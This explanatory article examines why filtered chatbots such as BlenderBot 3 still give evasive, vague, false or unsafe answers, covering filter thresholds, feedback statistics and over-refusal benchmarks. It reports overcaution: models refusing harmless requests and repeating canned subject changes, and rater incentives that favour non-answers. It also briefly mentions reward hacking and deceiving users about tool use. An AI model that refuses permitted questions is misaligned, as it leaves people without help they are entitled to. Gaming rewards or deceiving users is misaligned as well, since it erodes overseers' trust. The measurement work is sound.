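# Failures that remain in chatbots with safety filters: evasive, vague, false and unsafe answers

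## What does a safety filter do, and what did it leave uncaught?

A chatbot, or dialogue model, is a language model that a developer has trained further to hold a conversation. Many developers add a safety filter, a separate check that can block a user's message or the model's reply. The filter is usually a trained classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Developers build these filters to catch offensive or dangerous text, so a chatbot with a working filter can still dodge a direct question, answer vaguely or confidently state something false. An unsafe reply also occasionally gets through.

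*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes evasive, vague, false and unsafe answers from a chatbot that Meta had just opened to adults in the United States on a public website. Language models have improved greatly since then, but the case is still useful because Meta published details of how the model works and what the filter consists of, along with sample conversations in which the model or the filter failed.

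### From raw text to a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network processes a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of one. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The largest version of BlenderBot 3 has 175 billion parameters and started from OPT-175B, which Meta had pretrained on roughly 180 billion tokens, including Reddit discussions. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text plausibly, but the procedure doesn't reward politeness, or truth as such.

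In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) gave several models 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and human judges rated the replies. The judges found 59.4% of replies safe for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. An earlier version of BlenderBot did slightly worse, at 55%, although its developers had trained it further on dialogue.

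That further training, called fine-tuning, continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants. BlenderBot 3's fine-tuning used about four million examples from public datasets of questions and answers, small talk between paid crowdworkers, conversations in which one speaker had looked things up, and practical exchanges such as bookings. The target is still whatever the example contains at that point in the conversation, so a model fine-tuned on small talk also learns to produce the things people say about themselves in it.

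Preference training adds people's judgments of whole replies. Raters compare or score replies, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with higher predicted ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks the company gives to paid workers. The released BlenderBot 3 learned from feedback more simply. When crowdworkers received a poor reply, they supplied a better search query, source passage or reply, and the developers trained the model on these corrections.

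BlenderBot 3 also works in several steps. It determines whether to search the web and, if so, generates a query. An ordinary search engine returns documents, the model copies out a relevant passage, and then it generates a reply from that passage and the conversation so far. A similar sequence retrieves notes about the user from a long-term memory. The same network carries out every step except the search itself, and a code in the input marks which step to perform. Shuster and colleagues had the model copy the passage word for word to avoid invented facts, but the final reply can still misstate the passage.

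### The filter, step by step

The filter sits outside all of this. A single exchange with BlenderBot 3 runs as follows.

1. A user sends a message. A safety classifier processes it together with the earlier conversation and labels it safe or not safe, while a second check compares it with a list of keywords. If either one flags the message, the user gets a change of subject.
2. Separate checks cover particular topics, among them an intent to self-harm and medical matters such as covid. These have prepared messages of their own.
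3. If nothing has triggered so far, the model generates its reply.
4. The classifier and the keyword list check that reply before the user can see it. A flag again leads to a change of subject.
5. Whatever passes appears on the screen with a thumbs-down button, and the menu behind the button includes "Rude / Inappropriate" as a reason.

The change of subject is a fallback reply, a prepared message that replaces the blocked one. BlenderBot 3 follows the design of Xu and colleagues, whose system picked one of 1,087 harmless topics at random, asked "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and proposed the topic. The system then added the fallback to the conversation history, so the model could continue from it as if it had generated the reply itself.

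Shuster and colleagues checked what the user wrote, as well as the bot's replies, to keep the bot out of difficult conversations. Xu and colleagues point out that their models often copied the user's input, and that chatbots of that generation tended to agree with people more than contradict them, so an offensive message was a fair predictor of an offensive reply.

The classifier's training determines what it can catch, and its developers trained it on three datasets. The first contains Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, and the second contains messages that people wrote to slip past an earlier classifier. For the third, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies and label the results, which produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. All three datasets teach the classifier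 to separate safe text from unsafe text, and none has labels for problems such as a wrong date or an unanswered question.

Meta could have trained safety into the model instead, as it had with BlenderBot 2. In that method, developers take every training example that contains offensive language and replace the reply with a change of subject, so the model learns to change the subject on its own. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 180 provocative conversations. The model with safety trained in gave safe replies 78.3% of the time, while a model behind their best filter reached 94.4%, and users found the filtered model about as engaging as the unfiltered one. The BlenderBot 3 team chose the separate filter based on evidence of this kind. They also added one piece of safety training, on conversations in which a speaker recovers gracefully after saying something offensive.

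### Misses, false alarms and where to draw the line

A safety classifier usually scores how unsafe a reply is, for instance from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks replies that score above a threshold set by the developer. An unsafe reply that scores below the threshold is a miss, and a harmless one that scores above it is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

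Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 replies, of which 20 are unsafe, and the developer tries two thresholds (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Flagged | Unsafe replies caught | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 50% | 75% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 18 | 2 | 42 | 30% | 90% | 0.45 |

Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unsafe, here 15 out of 30 at the higher threshold. Recall is the share of unsafe replies that the filter catches, here 15 out of 20. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and it is high only when both are high. The higher threshold has the better F1 in this example, but a developer who worries more about misses than false alarms might reasonably choose the lower one and accept that 42 harmless replies will be replaced with an offer to change the subject.

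Xu and colleagues report F1 for the unsafe category, on a scale of 100. Their best classifier scored 80.8 on conversations with provocateurs, against 61.5 for the best one that had not trained on such conversations. This large gain was measured on a test set in which 944 of 2,598 messages were offensive, a much higher proportion than in ordinary conversation. If precision and recall were both about 81%, the classifier wrongly flagged some 11% of the safe messages. At the same error rates, in a chat where only 2% of messages are unsafe, about seven in eight flags would be false alarms. The true share is probably lower, since harmless messages in a hostile conversation are harder to tell apart from offensive ones than everyday messages are. But with any filter, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when the messages it is meant to catch are rarer.

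### The mistakes that remained

Shuster and colleagues end their evaluation with conversations between the 175-billion-parameter model and one of the authors, some chosen to show the model at its best and others to show "common mistakes". Because these examples are hand-picked, they show that a failure occurs but not how often. Users of the public site complained about roughly one reply in a hundred or fewer, depending on the kind of complaint.

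In one conversation about virtual reality, the human asked which games were available on Oculus, Meta's headset, and BlenderBot 3 avoided answering. This is an evasive answer, meaning a reply that does not address a question the model could properly have answered. BlenderBot 3 could search the web, where lists of Oculus games are easy to find, and the question is harmless. A refusal would have been justified if the human had asked for help with poisoning a neighbour. If the model had no way to find the answer, it should have abstained, which means saying openly that it did not know. A model can also decline a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. This is called over-refusal, and for the person asking it is a form of evasion.

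The filter can also cause evasive answers. When it blocks a harmless message by mistake, a user who asked a fair question is invited to discuss a random topic instead. The thumbs-down menu offered "Off Topic / Ignoring Me" as a reason, but a user who chose it had no obvious way to know whether the model or the filter had changed the subject.

Shuster and colleagues cite the same Oculus conversation as an example of vagueness, which overlaps with evasion. A vague answer stays on topic but is less specific than the question asked for and than the model could have been. In an invented example, "I love virtual reality, do you?" would evade the question about games, while "There are lots of great ones for every taste" would answer it vaguely. To compare how specific BlenderBot 3 and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, were, Shuster and colleagues asked both models for the latest news on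 300 subjects. Evaluators who could look things up then chose between the answers with the question "Which response is easier to invalidate?", which measures specificity because facts could contradict a specific statement. They chose BlenderBot 3's answer in 76% of the decided comparisons. InstructGPT more often replied that it had heard nothing lately, and Shuster and colleagues note that a model that always did so would count as truthful 100% of the time.

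An imprecise answer is fine when the evidence doesn't support a more precise one. For example, an honest forecaster gives a range when asked how many people will visit Coney Island next summer. Hedges such as "possibly" or "it depends" are also right when the answer does depend on something, but they are vague when the model has a definite answer and hedges anyway.

The most instructive factual error also concerns Coney Island. The model mentioned the Thunderbolt, a ride there, as if it were still standing, although the Wikipedia passage it was drawing on said the ride closed in 1982 and was demolished in 2000. The search had worked and the source was correct, so the error came from how the model used the passage. In another conversation, the model claimed to have taste buds, an error that didn't involve misreading a source. The authors remark elsewhere that the bot can seem sentient because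 it mimics messages that people wrote. The same explanation fits this claim, since people refer to their own sense of taste when they chat about food.

Both cases are factual errors, meaning false statements presented as true, whether the model invented them or misread a source. The category excludes disagreements over taste, such as which ride at Coney Island was the best. The demolition of the Thunderbolt, by contrast, is on record. Many questions fall between these two, especially in politics and medicine, so anyone counting errors first has to decide which questions have a settled answer.

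The last two examples are filter bypasses, in which an unsafe reply reaches the user although the filter is running, either by chance or because someone sought it. In a second conversation about virtual reality, the model gave a reply that could offend the user, and the filter let it through. The filter also passed an unsafe conversation about kidney transplants. This case is more troubling because the conversation also got past the pipeline's special check for medical matters.

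Whether a reply is unsafe is partly a matter of judgment. Shuster and colleagues write only that the virtual-reality reply "may be offensive". Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to estimate what share of the population would consider a reply unsafe, from almost nobody to half or more, and then reduced the answers to yes or no. The crowdworkers were English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this viewpoint is too narrow for other languages and places. A reply therefore counts as a bypass only if it breaks some agreed standard, not merely because one user dislikes it.

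Of the four failures, only the bypass is a miss as defined in the table above. The classifier had nothing to flag when BlenderBot 3 said nothing about Oculus games or described a demolished ride as still operating. Even a perfect score on the classifier's own test would not have changed those replies. Better precision and recall would have helped with the offensive remark, the transplant conversation, and evasions caused by false alarms.

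### How present systems differ

BlenderBot 3's developers relied on the filter for most of the blocking. In the chatbots of 2026, the model is trained to do most of the refusing itself, and filters add another layer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests that OpenAI ran on the model "without system-level safeguards", because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard. OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's trained refusals) also leave out the classifiers that run in the public product. OpenAI considers those classifiers additional protection that makes harmful help much harder to obtain. In a post on preparing the model for release, OpenAI lists the layers as trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers and offline detection.

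When refusal is built into the model, mistaken refusals can occur even without a filter. OpenAI therefore measures over-refusal separately, and finds that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless caveats to its answers.

The filter layer is easy to see in Anthropic's models because the company releases one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, is the same network with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the November release. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter, which corresponds to the lower threshold in the table, and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless requests.

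The fallback has also changed, from switching topics in BlenderBot 3 to having a less capable model answer when a biology question triggers Fable 5's filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, with the largest effect on everyday questions such as how to interpret lab results. If every fallback that disappeared had been a false alarm, at most about 15% of the biology questions the earlier filter flagged were flagged correctly.

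## How often does each failure occur?

Users of Meta's public BlenderBot 3 site pressed the thumbs-down button on 2–3% of the bot's messages. Meta later paid people to judge a sample of messages one at a time, and they rated about one in six of the bot's messages as bad.

### Complaints and ratings

Shuster and colleagues drew the first users to the site with a small advertising campaign and collected 9,197 messages from the 175-billion-parameter model. Users marked 1.15% of these messages as off topic or ignoring the user, 1.10% as nonsensical or incorrect, and 0.16% as rude or inappropriate. The last figure represents only about 15 messages, so a few users who were easily offended or marked messages as a prank could have changed it noticeably.

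Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used far more data in a follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They analyzed about 2.76 million bot messages from the launch on August 5, 2022 to November 17 of that year. They also had three crowdworkers label each of about 13,000 messages good or bad, with a reason if it was bad, and went with the majority. The bot wrote roughly half of these messages, and the people talking to it wrote the rest.

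| Reason | Users, first sample | Users, August to November | Paid raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the last turn | counted under off topic | counted under off topic | 6.4% |
| Off topic | 1.15% | 0.85% | 2.1% |
| Nonsensical (for users, also incorrect) | 1.10% | 1.04% | 6.0% |
| Repeating | – | – | 1.4% |
| Rude or inappropriate | 0.16% | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Spam or other | 0.58% | 0.21% | – |
| All bad messages | 3.0% | 2.2% | 16.9% |

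In the last column, inappropriate messages account for 1.1 of the 16.9 percentage points, so a safety filter that caught all of them would have removed about 6.5% of the bad messages. BlenderBot 3's filter was already running, so this estimate covers only the messages that remained after filtering.

Even 6.5% is probably generous. The filter replaces a blocked reply with a change of subject, which a rater could easily judge as ignoring the last turn. If raters rejected every such replacement, the total would still be 16.9%.

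Users' complaints give a similar result, with inappropriate messages making up just under 5% of everything they marked down between August and November. The two methods' estimates of how many replies were bad differ almost eightfold, but in both, few of the bad replies were the kind a safety filter is meant to catch. Both methods count every bad message equally, though an unsafe reply about a kidney transplant can do more harm than many irrelevant remarks about hobbies.

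### Why users complained so much less

Only 31% of users ever pressed a feedback button, and 81% of conversations contain no feedback. Raters judged 17.5% of the bot messages without feedback to be bad, about the same as the overall rate, so the lack of feedback is almost useless for judging whether a reply was good.

Users and raters also disagreed about the messages that users marked down. Raters called 38% of the "off topic" messages good, along with 46% of the "inappropriate" ones, 53% of the "nonsensical" ones and 70% of those marked down for other reasons.

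The thumbs-down button can also be measured as a detector of bad replies, using precision and recall as for the filters above. Users marked down about 55,800 messages. At the raters' rates, about 28,600 of those were bad, a precision of 51%. The same rates imply nearly half a million bad messages in the whole dataset, so users marked down about 6% of the bad messages, which is the button's recall.

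This calculation treats the raters' verdicts as the truth, which is debatable, because the person who asked a question knows best whether the reply was useful, and a rater only reads the exchange afterwards. The raters were also strict. Even in ordinary, friendly conversations, they judged 24.6% of the human messages bad and marked people as ignoring the last turn more often than the bot (9.1% against 5.8%). People often change the subject without evading anything, so the 6.4% in the table must include many ordinary changes of subject as well as dodged questions.

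Agreement between raters and users also depends on how the raters' votes are counted. In an earlier comparison, using the smaller 3-billion-parameter model, Shuster and colleagues found that raters agreed with 79% of users' dislikes, far more than the 51% above. But they counted a message as disliked if any one of three raters disliked it, while the follow-up required two. Suppose each rater independently has a 40% chance of disliking a message. Then at least one of the three will dislike it 78% of the time, but at least two will do so only 35% of the time. Real raters are not independent, and the models differed, but much of the gap could come from the voting rule alone.

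Complaints are an especially poor guide to unsafe replies. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of about a quarter of conversations. Raters found inappropriate bot messages four times as often in these conversations (2.4%) as in the others (0.59%). But users reported them at nearly the same rate in both groups, about 0.10%, probably because people who goad a bot into saying something rude are pleased when it works and don't report it.

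The 5% cutoff is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge. With a 1% cutoff, nearly half of the conversations count as adversarial. A public chatbot's failure rate also depends partly on who uses it, and the mix of users changed with publicity. During the small advertising campaign before release, people provoked the bot much less and talked less about divisive politics or Meta. After the press coverage, both topics became common.

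Complaints may still be good enough for comparing two versions of a chatbot, since the same biases affect both, and Meta's data give some support for this. After the company retrained the model on the collected conversations, bad messages fell from 14.7% to 5.6% by the raters' count, while complaints fell only from 1.63% to 1.40%. Raters also found fewer nonsensical replies (2.5%, down from 4.6%), but users reported more (0.52%, up from 0.38%). The user figures come from only 957 conversations, and Xu and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to sparse data.

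### Failures without a category

None of these counts gives a rate for vague answers, because neither the thumbs-down menu nor the raters' published list of reasons included vagueness. If a user asked which games were available and the chatbot answered that there were lots of great ones, the user could choose "Other" or the off-topic option, but would more likely ask again without giving feedback.

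The number of factual errors is also unclear, because the menu offered "Nonsensical / Incorrect" as a single choice, so garbled sentences and fluent falsehoods were counted together. Many falsehoods probably went unreported. For example, BlenderBot 3's remark about the Thunderbolt was on topic and sensible to anyone who didn't know that the ride had been demolished.

In a separate test, Shuster and colleagues asked crowdworkers directly about factual errors. The crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with the bot, judged every reply, and marked 2.1% as factually incorrect. Because they were judging their own conversations, they could also have missed plausible errors. They rated fewer than half of the replies as knowledgeable, and small talk leaves little room for factual mistakes. Audits that check claims against sources are better suited to measuring this failure.

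The failure rate also depends on what people want from the chatbot. In another test, crowdworkers asked BlenderBot 3 to help them with a task that required searching the internet, and judged 64.8% of its replies good. The share that was not good, about 35%, was roughly twice what raters found in the public conversations.

### Measuring chatbots on live traffic

Companies now report rates of unsafe replies that are too low to measure reliably with samples of a few thousand messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies from its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. At that rate, a sample the size of BlenderBot 3's first 9,197 messages would contain less than one violation on average.

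The estimate comes from deployment simulation, a method Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample real ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model grades these replies for particular kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model is released, the same grader checks its real replies so the researchers can see how accurate the forecast was.

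Measured failure rates depend heavily on whether the conversations are sampled at random. OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that error rates there don't represent average use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.2% of the difficult cases involving sexual content. In the simulation of ordinary traffic, the forecast for disallowed sexual content was 0.07%, more than seventy times lower. The difficult cases are still useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a new model has fixed them.

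Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning reward in training without doing the task as intended). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 35.2. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was on average no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better where rates had changed by at least half, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

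When failures are this rare, false alarms are as much of a problem for the grader as for a filter. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless replies, it would add about 10 per 100,000 to the measured failure rate, which is more than the estimated rate of harassment. OpenAI accepts that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Comparisons between two models graded in the same way are more reliable than the absolute rates, provided that the grader makes similar mistakes on both.

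The study by Williams and colleagues covers about 1.3 million conversations, but it excludes users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, as well as business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may well ask sensitive questions in exactly these conversations. The study tracks only disallowed content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, so it would normally not count a polite reply that dodges the question or is needlessly vague.

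OpenAI has also measured factual errors on production traffic. With web browsing turned on, it found at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of replies from the reasoning version of GPT-5, 11.6% from the standard version and 20.6% from the older GPT-4o. These models have since been replaced, but even the lowest rate equals 4,800 replies per 100,000, hundreds of times the harassment estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences between models and graders are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

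The two system cards from 2026 measure factual errors differently, by testing new models on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautions that error rates on it are likely to be much higher than in real use. The set also has a bias in the opposite direction. Users flag only the mistakes they notice, so the set contains few conversations in which a user believed a false answer.

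### Dissatisfaction in released chat logs

Outside researchers can study published conversations, though they can't see a company's private traffic. Meta released about 5.9 million BlenderBot messages with 154,000 pieces of feedback. Williams and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The resulting forecasts were weaker than those from private data but still informative.

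Public logs let researchers look for dissatisfaction in users' messages as well as in the buttons they press. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier "self-feeding" chatbot whose developers trained a model to judge from a user's next message whether they were satisfied with the last reply. Someone who never presses thumbs-down may still write "that's not what I asked" or repeat the question in more detail. The approach is therefore promising for counting evasive and vague answers, which the other counts mostly leave out.

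User dissatisfaction is an imperfect measure of failure. Users may be annoyed by a justified refusal or a correct answer they didn't want to hear, and may be pleased with a false answer stated confidently. Those who give up and close the window leave no complaint. Whoever collects the logs also influences which users appear in them, as Meta did through its publicity.

### Finding errors that are not on the list

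All the rates above depend on categories chosen in advance. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) presents SEEED, a system meant to find new ones automatically. A language model first summarizes a conversation, focusing on what may have gone wrong in the last reply. Two smaller networks then turn the conversation and the summary into lists of numbers, with training that gives similar errors similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into groups. If a group matches no known type of error, a language model writes a definition for it.

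To test this, the researchers took three collections of conversations with labeled errors and hid a quarter, half or three quarters of the error types during training. SEEED then assigned between 22% and 68% of the replies with hidden error types correctly, depending on the collection and how many types were hidden. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got between 0% and 49% right, even though its instructions defined all the types. Random guessing scored around 10%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so GPT-4o's scores don't show how well a language model could do on this task today.

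One of the hidden types, replies that are completely off topic or don't address the question, was close to evasion. SEEED identified 61% of these replies although it wasn't trained on the category, which it defined as a reply that strays from the topic or "fails to answer the posed question". This could have shown a developer that their feedback menu was missing an option for such replies.

SEEED can't measure how common any failure is, because the experiments assume that every conversation ends in an error. A system for live traffic would first have to separate bad replies from good ones, and Meta's users and raters often disagreed about which were which. The method also gives each reply a single error type, although a reply can be both vague and wrong, and the total number of types must be set beforehand. Two of the three collections are synthetic. The third contains real exchanges between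 people and chatbots, and SEEED did best on the hidden errors there, but the collection is small.

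## Why do chatbots avoid direct questions?

A chatbot may avoid a question because a filter replaced its reply, its developers trained it to change the subject, the people who rated its replies favoured non-answers, or the company restricts the topic. Several of these causes can affect the same question. Some evasions, such as BlenderBot 3's reply about Oculus games, don't fit any of them well.

### Filters that block harmless questions

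After a false alarm, the filter's fallback reply is itself an evasive answer, and a better model behind the filter wouldn't prevent it.

Researchers look for such cases with over-refusal tests, collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) are two early examples. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran these and eight other public collections on six models in August 2026. Of the 7,664 prompts, 5,914 were labeled harmless in the original collections. Two judge models from companies other than the tested model's developer classified each reply, and Jordan counted a refusal only when both agreed. Jordan also used technical data returned with each reply to separate refusals written by the model from blocks by the company's filter.

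The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused in three of the collections. It lists filter blocks only for Claude Opus 5, the only model with many.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by the filter | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
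| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest is now almost too easy to be useful. The newer collections consist of prompts meant to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rates of mistaken refusals they produce are probably far higher than ordinary users encounter.

Opus 5 has the lowest refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard when only the model's own replies are counted. When the safety filter's blocks are included, its rate rises to 23.6%, the third highest, and the filter accounts for nearly three quarters of those refusals.

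In Jordan's counts, Opus 5 itself told harmless prompts from harmful ones better than the filter did. Of the prompts labeled harmless, the filter blocked 517 and the model refused about 320. Of the 601 labeled harmful, the filter blocked about 135 and the model refused about 436. The filter therefore accounted for roughly 60% of the non-answers to harmless prompts, but about a quarter of those to harmful ones. Of the prompts that got past the filter, the model refused about 94% of the harmful ones and 6% of the harmless ones. This comparison may be unfair to the filter, which could be aimed at only a few kinds of harm, as Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity filters are.

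Filters mattered much less for the other models, whose evasion on these tests came mostly from the models themselves. Jordan recorded 146 blocks for GPT-5.6 Sol over the whole set of prompts, 57 for the two Gemini models together, and none at the input stage for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

Phrase matching, which counts refusals by their opening words, would have been misleading. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered anyway, so phrase matching put its refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%. Opus 5 declines more conversationally, so phrase matching found a rate of only 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%.

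Whether the models themselves refused depended heavily on what kind of answer the user asked for. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or a script, that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Jordan rewrote each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic and put it to the model four times. In 263 of the 265 cases, the model never refused. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 cases would have had no refusals by chance. The topic alone therefore did not cause the refusals, at least in these borderline cases.

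### Teaching a model to change the subject

Developers can train the fallback into the model, as Meta did with BlenderBot 2. In their follow-up study of BlenderBot 3's public conversations, Xu and colleagues tested several ways to do this and measured how each affected the rest of the model's conversation. They used the 3-billion-parameter version, which they had already trained to imitate replies that a reward model rated acceptable and avoid those it rated unacceptable.

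In the simplest version, the researchers replaced every bot message that a safety classifier had flagged with the same reply: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" They then added these conversations to the training set.

The researchers had each trained version of the model reply to real conversations, then scored the replies automatically. The safety classifier gave the share of safe replies, and the reward model gave the share that people would probably rate good. A third score measured how many words a reply shared with one written by an expert.

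| Training added | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations | Replies approved by the reward model | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| Unsafe replies as examples to avoid | 64.8% | 71.3% | 12.3 |
| One canned message | 99.4% | 39.7% | 13.8 |
| Varied canned messages | 99.4% | 87.7% | 15.6 |
| Varied messages, plus training against them in safe contexts | 99.6% | 90.4% | 17.2 |

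The single canned message nearly eliminated unsafe replies, but the reward model's scores fell by more than half because the chatbot also used the message in safe conversations. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the message appeared very often in the training set and nothing in it related to the conversation at hand. The chatbot could therefore learn that the message was likely in general without learning when to use it.

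To connect the model's message to the conversation, the researchers inserted a name or thing from the user's last message into one of several templates, so that the model would say that talking about that subject seemed sensitive. This restored most of the approval, though the lower overlap score suggests that the model still changed the subject too often.

The last version was also trained not to give canned messages in safe conversations. The researchers paired safe conversations with canned messages and marked the pairs as examples to avoid, so the training algorithm made those replies less probable. Approval returned to 90.4%, and almost all replies in the most hostile conversations remained safe. A model trained only on unsafe replies to avoid, with no examples of good ones, had often produced incoherent text.

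The safety scores of the last version and the one with a single canned message differ by only 0.2 percentage points in the most hostile conversations, and both score 100% in harmless ones. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to prefer the last version. They would see the problem only if they also measured the quality of the replies.

These scores have limits. A canned message is almost certain to pass a safety classifier, the reward model matched unanimous human raters only about 88% of the time, and the researchers didn't have people rate these versions of the model. Still, a fall from 90.4% to 39.7% is too large to blame on a slightly inaccurate reward model, and the explanation is plausible for any training set that repeats the same refusal many times. The method also trains the model to change the subject in harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly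 flags, and the model will continue to do so even if the developer later improves the filter.

### Raters who prefer non-answers

Preference training can produce the same habit without anyone writing a canned message. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI* how this probably happened to an earlier assistant from their company, Anthropic.

The company had collected two sets of ratings. In one, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke the assistant and compared its replies only by how harmful they were. A reply such as "I can't answer that" rarely loses the second kind of comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters find a careful answer to a sensitive question harmful one time in twenty and never find a non-answer harmful. The non-answer then wins one comparison in twenty and ties the rest. This advantage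 is small but consistent, so preference training can turn it into a strong habit of not answering.

The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable message from the user, it could also stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, even when the user moved on to something harmless.

For the 2022 tests, Bai and colleagues changed the instructions to crowdworkers, telling them to prefer the less evasive of two replies if both were equally harmless. The harmlessness score of the model trained on the old ratings then fell during the later stages of training. This score is an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often raters prefer a model's replies to those of other models. A separate score, for how harmful the replies were in absolute terms, kept improving. The model was probably becoming more evasive, which the old raters would have rewarded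 and the new ones penalized.

The evidence isn't conclusive. The researchers describe the cause only as likely, and they also used a different supplier of crowdworkers for the new tests. The absolute score came from another model's predictions on 64 hand-picked prompts. Nobody trained two otherwise identical assistants on ratings that differed only in the instructions given to raters, which would have shown whether the instructions were the cause.

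To fix this, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness ratings with comparisons by a model that followed written principles. Bai and colleagues report that the new assistant was virtually never evasive, although with too much training it began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". How much of today's evasion comes from raters is unknown, since it depends on the instructions each company gives them. The incentive to evade exists wherever raters judge harmlessness without considering whether the reply answers the question.

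### Topics that companies restrict

A company may also decide that its chatbot should avoid a topic, such as elections or self-harm, or handle it with special care. It can enforce this decision with a filter, training or standing instructions to the model. Here the company chooses evasion, at least for part of the topic, whereas the causes described so far produce it as a side effect.

Outsiders can rarely see such decisions directly, but a large gap between companies' refusal rates on the same questions suggests that one was made. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures refusals on biology research prompts. When harmless prompts used the standard wording, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused at most once in 180 trials, which also included prompts outside the harmless category.

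The harmless set contains only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so the percentages may not hold for other biology questions. Framing also affects refusals, and one alternative framing raised Nova Pro's rate from 0.6% to 86.7%. But the difference under the standard wording is much too large to be chance, and it fits Anthropic's cautious approach to biology, which the company relaxed somewhat in August with its update for Fable 5. The other companies' models aren't necessarily better calibrated, because a model that refuses almost nothing may also answer prompts it should refuse.

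Users seldom learn from the reply that a company rule was involved. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies. In a check against human coders, it identified the stated reason correctly in 72 of 77 refusals. The models declined in 77% of cases, and gave these reasons:

| Stated reason | Share of refusals |
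|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or improper | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The model's rules or the company's policy | 6% |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% |

These figures describe how models decline, not how often they do so wrongly, because the prompts were harmful and most of the refusals were probably justified. Nine in ten refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge. In 55% the model offered to help with something else or proposed another topic, and in 39% it gave safer information or advice. Current models therefore still change the subject, as BlenderBot 3's fallback did, but they usually say openly that they won't do what the user asked. This lets the user look elsewhere, whereas a change of topic alone may make them think the chatbot misunderstood.

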